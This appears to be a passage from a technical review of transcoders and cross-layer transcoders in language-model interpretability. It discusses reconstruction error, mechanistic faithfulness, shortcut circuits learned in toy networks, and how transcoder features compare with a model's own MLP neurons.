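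Reconstruction errors are also hard to compare when transcoders differ in sparsity. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders on two image generators, FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, with the same sparsity penalty. In the part of each model that processes the image, the normalized squared error was 0.04 to 0.23 for FLUX and 0.013 to 0.062 for Stable Diffusion. But the Stable Diffusion transcoders had 867 to 2,986 active features per token, compared with 137 to 584 for FLUX. Stable Diffusion's feature activations are about ten times smaller, so the same penalty had less effect on them. Its lower error therefore doesn't show that its MLP layers are easier to describe with a few features.

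With these differences in mind, the published errors look like this:

| Source | Replacement | Active features per token | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | CLT, 18-layer research model | 88 in all layers together | 0.115 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | CLT, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 235 in all layers together | 0.217 |
| Draye and colleagues | CLTs, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | Not given with the error | 0.2–0.3 |
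| Chatzoudis and colleagues | CLTs, CLIP vision models | 128 per layer in TopK versions | 0.05–0.15 |
| *DifFRACT* | Transcoders, FLUX.1[dev], image part | 137–584 per transcoder | 0.04–0.23 |

A low FVU doesn't ensure a small effect on predictions either. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream and SAEs on MLP outputs had similar FVUs, but the residual-stream SAEs raised the model's loss more. Keeping only an MLP layer's own most active neurons can also give a higher squared error than a transcoder but a lower KL divergence.

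### What the remaining error may consist of

The simplest explanation for the error is that the transcoders lack features for many concepts, most of them rare. Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained part "dark matter" and attribute it partly to CLTs being too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. The fall in error as transcoders get larger supports this explanation. So does the finding, noted by McDougall and colleagues, that wider SAEs contain features that narrower ones miss entirely. McDougall and colleagues still list measuring how much is missing, and how much it matters, as an open problem.

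Missing concepts probably explain only part of the error. In OpenAI's study, the best-fitting formula for SAE error included a remainder that didn't shrink as the number of features grew, but did shrink when more features could be active together. This would make sense if part of each activation were dense, meaning that it depends on many directions at once. A few active features can't reproduce that part, however many features the SAE has in total.

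The results with skip paths suggest that MLP outputs also have a dense part. Adding a matrix lowers the error at the same L0, which wouldn't happen if the sparse features could already account for everything linear. The improvement from MOLTs, which apply different matrices in different contexts, suggests that some of the dense structure varies with the input. Penalties on frequently active features may increase the error from missing dense structure, since they rule out features that could have represented it.

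Skip paths also help to narrow down what remains. If training has found the best skip matrix and bias for the given features, the error has a mean of zero and satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-\hat y)\,x^{\top}\big]=0$$

In a well-trained skip transcoder, no linear function of the layer's input can predict any of the remaining error, because otherwise a small change to the skip matrix would lower the squared error further. The remaining error must therefore come from nonlinear computation that the transcoder's features don't capture, whether that means rare concepts or something harder to represent.

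Products are an example of the harder kind. In a gated MLP layer, a neuron multiplies two numbers, $g$ and $u$, that it reads from the stream, while a transcoder feature applies a threshold to a single weighted sum. If $g$ and $u$ can each be only 1 or 2, two features are enough, because $\text{ReLU}(g+u-1)+\text{ReLU}(g+u-3)$ gives the right product in all four cases. If they can also be 3, features that read only the sum no longer work, because the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2) have the same sum but different products. The transcoder then needs more features that read $g$ and $u$ in other combinations, and more of them have to be active at once. It is unknown how much of the error in real models comes from such products.

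Some of the error may come from poor training. A CLT can use far fewer features than its nominal size because some are dead, as in the JumpReLU CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base. Poor tuning may also be why Anthropic's largest transcoders stopped improving. Draye and colleagues tried training on a better objective, the replacement score itself, but the results were unstable and noisy.

The evidence from SAEs applies only partly to transcoders. A transcoder can leave out information that the MLP layer doesn't use, so a concept that an SAE misses may not add to a transcoder's error. But unlike an SAE, a transcoder can have an encoder vector for every relevant concept in the input and still get the output wrong, because it hasn't learned how the MLP layer combines those concepts.

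## Whether the replacement works the way the model does (2025–2026)

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error could compute its outputs differently from the model. Similarly, one sorting program may swap neighbouring items until a list is in order while another merges sorted halves. Both produce the same list, so the output doesn't show which method was used. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for agreement in the steps as well as the outputs. They measure it by changing something inside both networks and comparing the responses.

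Transcoders have less freedom than this, because they have to match the model's MLP output at every layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this requirement to making two sorting programs have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same program. But Olah found that a transcoder can still work differently from the model within a single layer.

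### A feature that the layer doesn't have

Olah's toy layer computes the absolute value of each input coordinate with two neurons, since $|x|=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$. When each coordinate of the training inputs is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, a transcoder recovers the layer's neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in each of the first three coordinates and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that is active on this one input and produces the entire output for it. The layer has no such feature and computes this output with the same neurons it uses for other inputs.

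The sparsity penalty encourages the extra feature because memorizing the repeated input takes one active feature, while reproducing the layer's own neurons would take three. In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorization depended on the product of the input's frequency and the penalty's strength.

The two mechanisms give the same output on the repeated input but not on inputs near it. For example, a feature with activation $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ that writes $(1,1,1)$ matches the layer exactly when all three coordinates are 1. If an experimenter lowers the first coordinate to 0.7, the layer outputs $(0.7,1,1)$, but this feature on its own outputs $(0.7,0.7,0.7)$.

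Language models probably memorize some of the many repeated passages in their training text. A memorization feature in a transcoder may therefore reflect how the model works, but reconstruction error can't show whether it does.

### Perturbing both networks

Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness by making the same change in the 18-layer research model and in its local replacement model, which match exactly until they are perturbed. They altered the residual stream at one token by adding a random direction, adding a feature's encoder vector, or changing an earlier feature. They held attention patterns fixed in both models. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations and compared the resulting changes in the two models.

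One layer after the intervention, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the true change is $\delta$ and the replacement's is $\hat\delta$, the lowest error that rescaling $\hat\delta$ could achieve is

$$\min_s \frac{\|\delta-s\hat\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2}=1-\cos^2(\delta,\hat\delta)$$

which is 0.36 for a similarity of 0.8. The replacement therefore gets the size of the change about right at this distance, and most of the error comes from its direction.

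Further on, the two models diverge considerably. The direction of the change gets worse gradually, while its size can become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalization scales are responsible. If a perturbation doubles the length of the residual stream, the real model halves everything the next layer reads from it, but the local replacement model still divides by the old length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the same reason for caution about interventions that would change these scales.

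On this test, larger CLTs matched the direction of the model's responses slightly less well and made larger errors in magnitude, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. Per-layer transcoders and CLTs had similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders had lower squared error one layer after the intervention, but in the largest versions it grew slightly faster over the following layers.

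The attribution graphs did better in a separate test on 20 prompts. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how much the activations of later features changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs identically. Influence was also better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output for estimating how much removing the feature would change the model's predictions.

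A graph can thus help researchers choose which features to investigate even if the replacement model responds poorly many layers later. But influence has no sign, so the correlation doesn't test whether one feature excites or suppresses another.

### Why direct edges nearly always pass

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions comes from calculating both in the same way. To avoid double counting, Ameisen and colleagues hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer during an intervention. Suppose a graph has an edge of 3.3 from feature A to feature B, and B reads the residual stream at the end of this range. Removing A subtracts its decoder vectors from the stream. B's input then falls by the product of A's activation, A's decoder vectors and B's encoder vector, which is the same product used to compute the 3.3.

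With attention and normalization held fixed, this result is guaranteed, even if A and B were random vectors that corresponded to nothing in the model. The experiment is informative only after the fixed range, where the model's own MLP layers run again. If the graph contains a chain from A through B to feature C, the test is whether C changes as expected. The correlation of 0.72 includes pairs of features connected by direct edges, so it probably overstates how well the graphs predict these indirect effects.

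The intervention tests in the case studies were also lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They tried several fixed ranges and used the one with the largest effect. To change the model's answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations rather than to zero. In the "DAG" example, suppressing the group that promotes A as the second letter had only a minor effect at a strength of −1, but a visible one at −5. They attribute this partly to the group having only one feature, while the corresponding group for D has six.

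### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

Real language models don't come with a list of their true intermediate steps. For *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which began as a one-week project and went on to the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Lange and colleagues therefore built a network whose steps they knew. It computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b)\ \text{AND}\ (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

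where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If they are the same, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron,

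$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

which is 1 only if both XORs are true. With $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$ and $d=1$, for example, $e$ and $h$ are 1 and the answer is $2-1=1$. With $c=d$, only $e$ is 1 and the answer is 0. All nine values occupy separate directions in the residual stream, so an experimenter can remove any one of them cleanly.

Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly. On average, about two features were active in the first layer, but none were ever active in the second. Its reconstruction of the second layer's output came entirely from first-layer features, through their additional decoder vectors.

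Eight first-layer features performed all of the CLT's computation, acting as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each activated on a case where one XOR is false. A circuit read from this CLT would run directly from the inputs to the answer, although the real network needs its second layer to produce the answer.

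The per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the network perfectly, but they kept both steps. In the second layer, their encoders read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and features were active only when the answer was true. Their design didn't guarantee this, because the original inputs are still in the stream when the second layer reads it, and a per-layer transcoder could have built the same lookup table there.

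The shortcut works because one layer is enough for this function. One can write the answer as

$$i=\sum_{s,t\in\{1,-1\}}\text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b)+t(c-d)-3\big)$$

For each of the four true inputs, exactly one term is $2+2-3=1$, and on all other inputs every term is zero.

The formula above gives the same answer as the original two-layer network for all inputs between −1 and 1, so testing values in that range that were not in the training set, such as $a=0.8$, would not expose the shortcut. The two can differ only outside that range. For example, with $a=1.5$, $b=-1$ and $c=d$, the network outputs 0.5 and the formula outputs 0. The trained CLT has different weights from this formula, so it might fail at smaller input values.

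The difference appears if an experimenter removes $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ from the stream before the second layer reads them. The network's output becomes 0, but the CLT still outputs 1 because it has already computed its activations.

Lange considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions about new inputs, though one can object that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. For example, two systems could multiply all numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and a description of how one works would still be wrong about the other. By Lange's standard, a CLT that uses only first-layer features cannot be faithful to the toy network, however accurate it is, because the network takes two steps.

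### Why training rewards the shortcut

The CLT's loss depends on reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, not on whether the CLT preserves the model's intermediate steps. The sparsity penalty even favours removing those steps, because an already active feature can write to another layer with little additional penalty.

In the toy network, a first-layer feature for one of the true inputs has to write two intermediate values, so its decoder vector has a length of $\sqrt2$. Writing the final answer as well raises the length of its joined decoder vectors to $\sqrt3$. If the constant $c$ in the penalty times the activation is 1, the cost rises from $\tanh(\sqrt2)\lambda\approx0.89\lambda$ to $\tanh(\sqrt3)\lambda\approx0.94\lambda$. A separate feature in the second layer would cost $\tanh(1)\lambda\approx0.76\lambda$, about 15 times as much as this increase. (This leaves out the rescaling of activations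 before training.)

Shallow shortcuts usually need more features than the computation they replace, but the sparsity penalty depends on the features that are active, so a large lookup table incurs little penalty if only a few entries are active at a time. The number of available features limits how large the table can be. A table for 16 inputs fits easily, but most language tasks have far too many possible inputs for one.

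Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy to try first is to change the penalty so that it adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately, instead of using their joined length. For the earlier feature with 16 decoder vectors of length 1, this gives 16 instead of 4. Sixteen separate features would give the same total, so the penalty no longer seems to favor the single feature.

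Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3, tried summing the lengths of the decoder vectors and saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. The lengths also varied more, which made it harder to choose $c$.

The tanh may explain why the change did so little. The table compares one feature that writes to 16 layers with 16 separate features, where every decoder vector has length 1 and costs are multiples of $\lambda$:

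| $c$ × activation | One feature, joined length | One feature, summed lengths | 16 separate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.19 |

For weakly active features, summing the lengths removes most of the reduction in penalty that comes from merging. For strongly active ones, the tanh is close to its maximum of 1, so the penalty on a single feature is about $\lambda$ however many layers it writes to. Applying the tanh to each layer's decoder vector separately and then adding the results would penalize the single feature as much as the 16 separate ones. It would also remove the incentive to merge features that belong together.

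### Activity in the early layers

If CLTs take such shortcuts in language models, they should rely disproportionately on early features. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens, about 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also trained these jointly, with one summed loss, so joint training alone doesn't explain the CLT's imbalance.

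The pattern is weaker in a larger model. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues found that the number of active CLT features peaked in layer 16 of 36, with both Cross-Layer TopK and JumpReLU. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of active features in each layer under Cross-Layer TopK correlated with how hard that layer was to reconstruct, at 0.85. The first few layers didn't fit this trend, for the reason that Lange and colleagues give. The penalty in Zhuo and colleagues' JumpReLU run doesn't depend on decoder vectors, so writing to more layers didn't increase it, but most of the activity still didn't move to the first layer. Presumably the middle layers compute things that features reading from earlier layers can't easily predict.

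Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, split evenly among memorized passages, hand-written prompts and ordinary web text. They summed each graph's positive edges by the layer at which the source feature reads. For the per-layer transcoders, the total grew fairly steadily with depth, while for the CLT nearly all of it came from the first two layers.

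Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but a faithful CLT could produce a similar shift. All of a cross-layer feature's output counts towards the layer where the feature reads, even what it writes 20 layers later. For example, when the CLT merged the Copenhagen features, the credit for the later copies moved to the first one. The totals therefore don't show whether the CLT merged copies or lost a step.

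### Two accounts of a software licence

The clearest disagreement in a real model comes from the MIT licence, a short software licence found in many code repositories. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability.

In the graph from per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features together produce this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The verb features receive input from the earlier verbs in the list. The "sell" features receive input from features for "and/or" and for software licences, and directly from words in the licence. On this account, the model applies general grammar and adds a memorized correction.

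The CLT's graph also has a "sell" feature and one that is active on the commas in this particular list. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers, and those features either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb features. If this graph is accurate, the model looks up a memorized continuation without using grammar.

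The researchers checked that the verb features weren't specific to the licence. A language model wrote 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with verb lists and on none of the others. When the researchers steered the features in the negative direction, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same change made it prefer forms such as "publishing" in an invented licence.

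The features' activity on other prompts is good evidence that they represent something general. The steering result is weaker evidence, for much the same reason that direct edges nearly always pass. The features are in layers 22 and 25, counting from 0, of a 26-layer model. Little or no MLP computation follows them, so adding or subtracting a vector that promotes present-tense verbs would change the verb form whether or not the model normally uses that vector.

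Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT's account of this prompt could be correct. The model may have memorized the licence as a shallow lookup, in which case the intermediate step in the per-layer transcoders is an artifact. Alternatively, the CLT may have missed one feature by chance. They argue that the loss makes such omissions systematic, but a single case can't establish this, and the group was working on more cases.

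### Cross-layer writing and the model's neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* approaches the question through the model's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two public CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B, at four layers each. For every feature, they measured how much of its squared decoder length goes to layers after the one where it reads:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{l'>l}\|d^{(l')}\|^2}{\sum_{l'\ge l}\|d^{(l')}\|^2}$$

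A feature that writes only to its own layer has $r=0$. The merged Copenhagen feature, whose decoder vectors have lengths 1, 2 and 4, has $r=20/21\approx0.95$.

In all eight cases, $r$ was negatively correlated with the cosine similarity between the feature's encoder vector and that of the closest neuron in the same layer. The correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93. Features that didn't resemble any neuron mostly had an $r$ above 0.8. In late layers, a separate cluster of features that did resemble neurons had values around 0.5.

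Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that cross-layer connections are not faithful to the model's computation, but call the result preliminary. The result fits the shortcut argument, since a feature that jumps ahead to the result of a later step wouldn't be expected to match a neuron. But a feature that correctly represents a computation spread over several layers might not match any single neuron either. A neuron writes only to its own layer, so features that copy neurons should have lower values of $r$. The correlation shows that the features that distinguish CLTs from per-layer transcoders also tend to match the model's neurons least, but it doesn't show how many of those features misrepresent the model's computation.

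### Detecting and preventing shortcuts

The most direct check is to break the connection between two layers in the model. The behaviour should persist if the layers work in parallel, and fail if the later one depends on the earlier one, as in the XOR network. The check is easy in that network because every value has its own direction. In a language model, researchers first have to find the direction that carries the intermediate result, and a CLT that skipped the intermediate step won't provide it. Comparing the CLT's graph with one from per-layer transcoders can suggest where to look.

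Apart from summing the decoder lengths, Lange and colleagues propose several changes to training that they have not systematically tested:

- **A limit on how far features write.** If each feature could write to only five layers, a CLT for an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. This would prevent the longest jumps, but the shortcut in the XOR network spans only two neighbouring layers, so it would still fit.
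- **A penalty on uneven activity across layers.** This could force the CLT to invent features for layers that do very little.
- **A reward for features whose activations follow those of real neurons.** This would tie the CLT to the model's internal states at each layer, but it assumes that neurons are the right units to follow.

Olah tested another approach on the absolute-value layer, by training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The memorized feature in that example makes all three output coordinates depend on all three inputs, whereas in the real layer each output depends only on its own input. Comparing full Jacobians would be very expensive in a large model, but there is a cheaper equivalent. If $v$ is a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

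$$\mathbb E_v\,\big\|J_{\text{MLP}}v-J_{\text{TC}}v\big\|^2=\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

so training can compare how the two layers respond to small changes in random directions. With this term in the loss, the memorized feature disappeared, although some of the remaining features were slightly distorted.

Olah describes these results as very preliminary. A transcoder could match the Jacobian spuriously by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which change the Jacobian while barely being active. A perfect match may also be undesirable in a model with superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, its activity adds one strong direction to the Jacobian and about nine weak ones unrelated to the feature. A transcoder that reproduced all ten directions would also copy the interference it was meant to remove.

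## Whether transcoders add to what the model's own neurons show (2026)

Training a transcoder makes sense only if researchers can learn more from its features than from the MLP layer's own neurons. Using the neurons requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. Like transcoder features, neurons have input and output vectors, so researchers can trace connections between them in much the same way. Researchers had moved away from neurons because many are polysemantic, and the first direct comparison with transcoders seemed to support that choice.

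### The thresholded-neuron baseline

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with the neurons of their 18-layer research model. They made the neurons sparse by setting activations below a threshold to zero, and tried a range of thresholds. Neurons were easier to interpret at higher activations. But at every trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, both CLTs and per-layer transcoders had much lower reconstruction error than the neurons, and their features scored better on two automated measures of interpretability. For the attribution graphs, they chose the threshold at which neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest transcoders. The neuron graphs also scored worse, though Ameisen and colleagues wrote that they could still give useful insights.

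Part of this gap may come from the thresholding, which discards the weaker neurons' contributions without replacing them, whereas training adjusts a transcoder's active features to make up for the inactive ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that the comparison left out the simplest alternative, a graph of all the neurons with no threshold. Such a graph has no error nodes, so its replacement score is 1. But its size is a problem, so the important question is how few neurons can account for a behaviour.

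A second comparison from 2025 was more favourable to neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compared neurons, SAEs and transcoders on a standard set of SAE tests, and all three scored in a similar range. In sparse probing on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, for example, the transcoder scored 0.854 and the neurons 0.827. However, the neurons of a randomly initialized model scored 0.798, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that a unit represents anything the model has learned.

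The same study found that most transcoder features had no close counterpart among the neurons. The study suggests that transcoders may invent features, but the result would be the same if transcoders found concepts that the model spreads over many neurons. The ten most active neurons reproduced only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 64% for the transcoder.

### Circuits made of neurons

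Arora and colleagues looked for small circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons at each token position. Their first task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the researchers measured this preference as the difference $m$ between the two logits. They scored each neuron by comparing its activation $a$ on this text with its activation $a'$ on a version with a singular subject:

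$$\text{score} = (a-a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The method computes the gradient with attention patterns and normalization scales frozen, as in an attribution graph. The MLP layers need one more step, because a gated neuron multiplies two numbers: $g$, the dot product of the layer's input with the gate vector, and $u$, its dot product with the other input vector. SiLU multiplies $g$ by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1, so the activation is $s\,g\,u$, and the method holds $s$ fixed. If $s=1$, $g=3$ and $u=2$, the activation is 6. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives $3\times2=6$ for $g$ and $2\times3=6$ for $u$, which counts the activation twice. The method therefore halves both, so the two contributions of 3 add up to 6.

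Arora and colleagues took the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and tested it in two ways. They set all the other neurons to their average activations, which should preserve the model's preference for the right verb, or did the same to the circuit's neurons, which should remove it. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

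They attribute the difference from earlier, less favourable results to their choice of neurons and their scoring method. Earlier work on circuits had often used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as its "neurons", but these have no special role, since the layer's output matrix mixes all the hidden neurons. Using the hidden neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The scoring method then closed the remaining gap with SAEs. It needs only one backward pass, while the more common method they compared it with used ten.

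However, the researchers compared neurons with SAEs, so the result doesn't show that neurons match transcoders. The links between neurons were also much less sparse than the neurons, so a circuit with few neurons can still have too many links to read. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 links to preserve more than 80% of the preference.

The second task was to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Anthropic's researchers had already used a CLT to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. For Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues then picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that the CLT study had found: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital, and saying "Austin".

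Picking 23 neurons by hand to match a known explanation is weak evidence, because a list of 257 descriptions is likely to contain some that fit. The interventions are more convincing. Rescaling the activations of each group changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for states, and the changes made sense. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. For most of a set of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

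Neuron circuits can also guide edits to a model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes an experiment with Gemma 3 27B in which a user keeps rejecting the model's answers to impossible puzzles, and the model shows increasing signs of distress. Tracing through neurons and filtering the results with a language model identified 41 neurons. Reversing these neurons' output vectors and multiplying them by four reduced the share of conversations with high distress ratings from 66% to 31%, and the model's scores on two general benchmarks didn't change.

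### Splitting a gated neuron in two

In that study, Shabalin and Piotrowski wanted to compare neurons with transcoder features on equal terms. Gated neurons make this awkward because they have two input vectors and their activations can be positive or negative.

The researchers found that strong activations are simpler. They nearly always occur when $g$ is positive, and $u$ is then positive about as often as it is negative. For large positive $g$, SiLU returns almost exactly $g$, so the activation is close to $g\,u$ and its gradient with respect to the layer's input is

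$$\nabla_x a \approx u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$$

If $g$ and $u$ are about equal, this points along $w_{\text{gate}}+w_{\text{up}}$. If $u$ has the same size as $g$ but is negative, the activation becomes more strongly negative along $w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{up}}$. Each neuron therefore works like two units. One has the encoder vector $w_{\text{gate}}+w_{\text{up}}$ and writes the neuron's output vector. The other has the encoder vector $w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{up}}$ and writes the negative of that vector.

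For example, let $w_{\text{gate}}=(1,0)$ and $w_{\text{up}}=(0,1)$. The input $(3,3)$ gives an activation of about 9, and $(3,-3)$ gives about −9. A researcher who ranked texts by the absolute value of the activation would see two unrelated sets of texts mixed and might call the neuron polysemantic, although each sign corresponds to one clear direction. The approximation holds only when $g$ and $u$ are of similar size, and it doesn't cover weak activations.

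Keeping the $k$ units with the strongest activations and setting the rest to zero turns the MLP layer into a narrow TopK transcoder without training. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons per layer, this transcoder has 20,480 units, while the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for the same model have up to 262,000 features. Shabalin and Piotrowski mostly used values of $k$ between 32 and 128.

### A worse reconstruction with better predictions

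On its own, the pruned layer is a poor replacement. In Gemma 3 4B its unexplained variance was above 1, worse than always outputting the mean, which agrees with the 2025 baseline. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single matrix $W$ and a bias to correct the pruned output:

$$\hat y = W\sum_{i\in\text{top }k} a_i\,d_i + b = \sum_{i\in\text{top }k} a_i\,(W d_i) + b$$

On the right-hand side, every unit still has one fixed output vector, $Wd_i$ in place of $d_i$. The matrix can only stretch, shrink or rotate the active neurons' outputs, for instance to make up for weaker neurons whose outputs usually point in the same direction. It can't add a concept that the active neurons lack.

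This correction brought the KL divergence below that of transcoders, and the result held across several models, but the unexplained variance stayed well above that of transcoders. Adding a skip path and further terms lowered the unexplained variance but barely changed the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour, as in the earlier example of a transcoder that copies the large number $u$ while later layers use only the small number $v$.

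The comparison favors the neurons, though, because the training loss for the correction included the KL divergence, which the standard transcoder loss leaves out. Fine-tuning every transcoder in the comparison on a loss with a KL term, as McDougall and colleagues did for a few of their networks, would show how much of the gap comes from the loss and how much from the units.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

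Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from both transcoder features and neurons, and found that many of the features had a matching neuron with similar links, top-activating texts and effects on the logits. They call such a feature a neuron feature, and identify it by requiring its encoder and decoder vectors to have cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Chance would not produce such a match, because in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, the best of 20,480 random directions would reach a similarity of only about 0.09. In most transcoders the neuron features also form a separate cluster, so the exact threshold matters less.

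The researchers examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Neuron features were usually a minority of a transcoder's features, but they were active more than ten times as often as the others. Two thirds of the way through the models, they made up between 38% and 83% of all feature activations. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the feature nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested, and about 38% for that one.

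The share grew with model size in Gemma 3, where all four transcoders below have 262,000 features:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Share of activations | Share of activations, stricter threshold, second half of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
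| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

The third and fourth columns describe one layer, two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last column uses a threshold of 0.7 and averages over all layers in the second half. The share of activations doesn't rise steadily in these averages. The dictionary share does rise in them, so that result is more robust. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this rise to the number of neurons, which grows while the number of features stays the same. This explains only part of the rise, because the largest model has about three times as many neurons as the smallest but more than six times the dictionary share. The largest model's transcoder has 97,000 neuron features for 43,008 signed units, so it must also contain several copies of many neurons.

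On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature seems to keep only part of what its neuron responds to. The typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron was among the 32 strongest. In a sample of close matches, the neuron's activation still predicted whether the feature was on, with a typical AUC of 0.98, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0.5 means chance.

Addition in Llama 3.1 8B is an example of this correspondence. Other researchers had traced it to 28 neurons in layer 18, and setting these to zero cut the model's accuracy from about 94% to 24%. In a public transcoder with 131,000 features, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 that write to the same part of the residual stream as the neurons. Of these, 63 had output vectors close to those of the neurons. Removing all 87 cut accuracy to 30.6%, while removing only the 63 cut it to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 alone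 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artifacts of training. But the drop from 75.2% to 30.6% when they are removed along with the 63 suggests that they serve as a backup.

### Training the same transcoder twice

If a feature describes something in the model, a second training run should produce it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as stable if the other run had a feature with similar encoder and decoder vectors, using a similarity threshold of 0.7 for both.

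| Transcoder | Features | Neuron features | Stable features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32,000 | 8,100 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| TopK | 256,000 | 14,200 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| TopK | 1 million | 11,500 | 22,000 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 13,000 | 67,000 | at most 13,000 |

In the TopK transcoders, nearly all neuron features were stable, and most stable features were neuron features until the dictionary reached a million features. Quadrupling the dictionary from 256,000 features to a million added only 1,600 stable ones, bringing the total to 22,000. The researchers note that this total is close to the layer's 20,480 signed units, and they see little reason to expect wider transcoders to find many more stable features. But the two numbers are close partly by coincidence, since more than half of the 22,000 stable features aren't neuron features.

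The JumpReLU transcoder's results weaken the argument considerably. It had more than three times as many stable features as the TopK transcoder of about the same size, and at least four fifths of its stable features matched no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave these features for future work. The Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen transcoders in their survey all use JumpReLU, so the claim that only neuron features are reproducible may not apply to many transcoders in use.

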